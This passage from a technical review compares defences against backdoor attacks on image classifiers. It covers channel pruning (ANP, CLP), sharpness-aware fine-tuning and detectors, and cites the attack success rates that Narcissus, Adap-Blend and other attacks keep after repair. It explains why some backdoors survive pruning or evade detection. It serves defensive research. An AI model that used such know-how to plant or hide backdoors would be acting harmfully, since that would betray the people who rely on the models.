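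The same reasoning may explain why barely visible triggers can be easy to prune. WaNet and BppAttack change an image only slightly, and in a direction that doesn't affect an ordinary classifier's output, so the backdoored network has to amplify that change a great deal to alter the label. The researchers similarly suggest that such attacks need more influential features because they change the pixels so little.

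Adap-Blend probably works differently. It trains with weakened pieces of the trigger and some correct labels, so no single piece reliably predicts the target label. The network may instead learn to add up weak evidence over many channels. Such a backdoor could occupy more than the roughly one-tenth of a layer's channels that CLP can prune, and ANP would have to lower many masks at once. Nobody has shown that this happens in the Adap-Blend network, but counting the channels with high trigger-activated change would be one way to check.

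Networks trained so that no channel stands out kept most of their attack success under every pruning method tested, which is consistent with the general account.

However, the prominence of an attack's features on CIFAR-10 does not predict whether it survives pruning on other datasets. WaNet's features were prominent on CIFAR-10, but it survived CLP on the ImageNet subset. BadNets survived CLP on CIFAR-10 and Blended survived RNP, although ANP removed both. Those results depend on how each method ranks channels, so the attack's properties alone can't explain them.

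### Changing the weights instead of removing channels

The same tests include a more successful method that also perturbs weights. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, the method of Zhu and colleagues that lowers large norms, retrains the whole network to stay accurate under a harmful weight change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\xi\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\xi)$$

θ denotes the network's weights, ξ is the perturbation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the defender's clean images. $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Multiplying ξ by the inverse of $T_\theta$ divides each change by the absolute value of the corresponding weight, so the limit ε applies to relative changes.

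With ε = 0.1 and two weights of 3 and 0.5, the perturbation can change the first by 0.3 or the second by 0.05. If it changes both weights by the same proportion, it can change them by 0.21 and 0.035. At each step, the method finds a perturbation that raises the loss, computes the update that would lower the loss at the perturbed weights, and applies that update to the original weights. "Sharpness" is how steeply the loss rises around the current weights.

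Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is similar to ANP, since both search for relative changes that cause errors on clean images. ANP limits the change to each neuron separately and then deletes neurons, while sharpness-aware fine-tuning sets one limit for all the weights together and deletes nothing. It can therefore weaken a channel's response to the trigger while preserving what the channel does on clean images.

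On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the attack success rate to 23.98% for Narcissus, 22.40% for Adap-Blend, and at most 5.24% for the other ten attacks. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 points, about as much as with ANP. Ordinary fine-tuning can also adjust every weight, but it left Narcissus at 92.91% and Adap-Blend at 98.73%, so the perturbation must account for much of the improvement.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* also compares the weights before and after repair. In networks with the published attacks, sharpness-aware fine-tuning changed a few channels much more than the rest, although it could have spread its changes evenly. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning works better than pruning because it can adjust all the channels, whereas CLP alters only the few it removes.

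About a quarter of triggered images still reached the target label, so the repair was incomplete, and the results were worse on other data. After sharpness-aware fine-tuning, attack success on traffic signs was 54.55% for Narcissus and 32.26% for AdvDoor. On the ImageNet subset, it was 83.37% for Narcissus, 98.90% for AdvDoor and 76.00% for SSDT. The default schedule had reduced accuracy on this subset to 46.5%, so the researchers shortened it to 25 epochs, which kept accuracy close to its original level.

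Even so, on the ImageNet subset the method reduced the attack success rate to 0.66% for WaNet and 0.68% for the input-aware attack, compared with 99.78% and 84.49% after CLP. It lowered accuracy only slightly for WaNet and by about four points for the input-aware attack, so CLP failed on these attacks because it pruned the wrong channels.

AdvDoor's results on the ImageNet subset are harder to interpret. Its trigger is designed to push images towards the target class and might do so even in a network with no backdoor. This effect must be small on CIFAR-10 after repair, since sharpness-aware fine-tuning left only 1.23% attack success. Applying the trigger to a benign network would show how much of the remaining success on the ImageNet subset comes from a backdoor.

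### A wider range of networks

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, the 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues, tests ANP and CLP more broadly. It covers eight attacks, four architectures and three datasets in 122,236 experiments. It doesn't include Narcissus or Adap-Blend, so its results can't confirm that these two attacks survive pruning in general.

The survey confirms that a low median can hide many failures. Median attack success was low for both ANP and CLP, but each had a long tail of networks in which the backdoor survived. The twelve-attack results for CLP are similarly skewed, with a median of 2.8% and an average of 22.7%. The survey also found that BadNets results varied widely for most methods, and that the share of poisoned images had little effect on most methods. Both findings make the 49% attack success for BadNets after CLP less surprising.

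In the survey, ANP and CLP performed about as well as fine-pruning overall, but in the twelve-attack test, fine-pruning left a median attack success of 83%, far higher than ANP or CLP did.

Dunnett and colleagues tested a ResNet, a VGG, an EfficientNet and a MobileNet, but no InceptionNeXt. The results of both sensitivity methods depended on the architecture. CLP reduced accuracy much more on EfficientNet than on the other networks, and attack success after pruning varied considerably there. After ANP, attacks succeeded more often on MobileNet, the family for which Wu and Wang had already needed a smaller perturbation budget.

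After ANP and after sharpness-aware fine-tuning, attacks succeeded more often on harder datasets. The survey, whose datasets range from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, doesn't list CLP among the methods with that trend. This adds to the suspicion that CLP's collapse on the ImageNet subset had more to do with the network or the image size than with the number of classes.

Dunnett and colleagues also conclude from the scatter plots in CLP's paper that pruning may not be the best strategy, because most filters react to the trigger at least a little and the filters do not form two distinct clusters. The plots cover only one network and one attack, and no new measurement supports the conclusion. Their reading is also compatible with the finding that removing the most reactive channels stops ten attacks, since a few channels can carry most of the effect even if no clear gap separates them from the rest.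 Without such a gap, however, the defender has no clear point at which to stop pruning.

Whether a backdoor survives can depend on when pruning stops. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues used ANP to prune as much as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy. ANP removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks and left an average attack success of 51%.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning and shared adversarial unlearning were the only two methods in the survey that clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Shared adversarial unlearning searches for image changes that fool the original and the repaired network in the same way, then trains the repaired network to resist them. Both methods lowered median attack success and made it more consistent, but they lost more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning lost more accuracy when clean images were scarce, and attack success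 against it changed markedly when fewer training images carried the trigger.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments for their 2025 review but tested neither ANP nor CLP. All four researchers behind the twelve-attack test also worked on the review, so it is not fully independent. The most relevant results are for BAN, which also perturbs neurons, though the review covers it only as a detector. On CIFAR-100, BAN and two other detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

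Repair was also difficult. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues tried against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, those with the lowest attack success reduced accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace, which acts during training, came closest to a usable compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% accuracy. Default settings also transferred poorly between datasets, as they did for CLP.

### Surviving pruning is not the same as being undetectable

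Adap-Blend withstood ANP and CLP, but other methods can detect it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that tries to separate a class's ordinary features from those of a backdoor. The detector performed very well against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. A defender who detects a backdoor can reject the network even without a way to repair it.

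Narcissus is harder both to prune and to detect. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) presents a defence built on LoRA, a technique for training small additions to a network's weights. Narcissus defeated every method in that study for identifying the target class. The defence could remove the backdoor once the researchers supplied the correct class, but both of its own probes picked the wrong class on three of four CIFAR-10 architectures.
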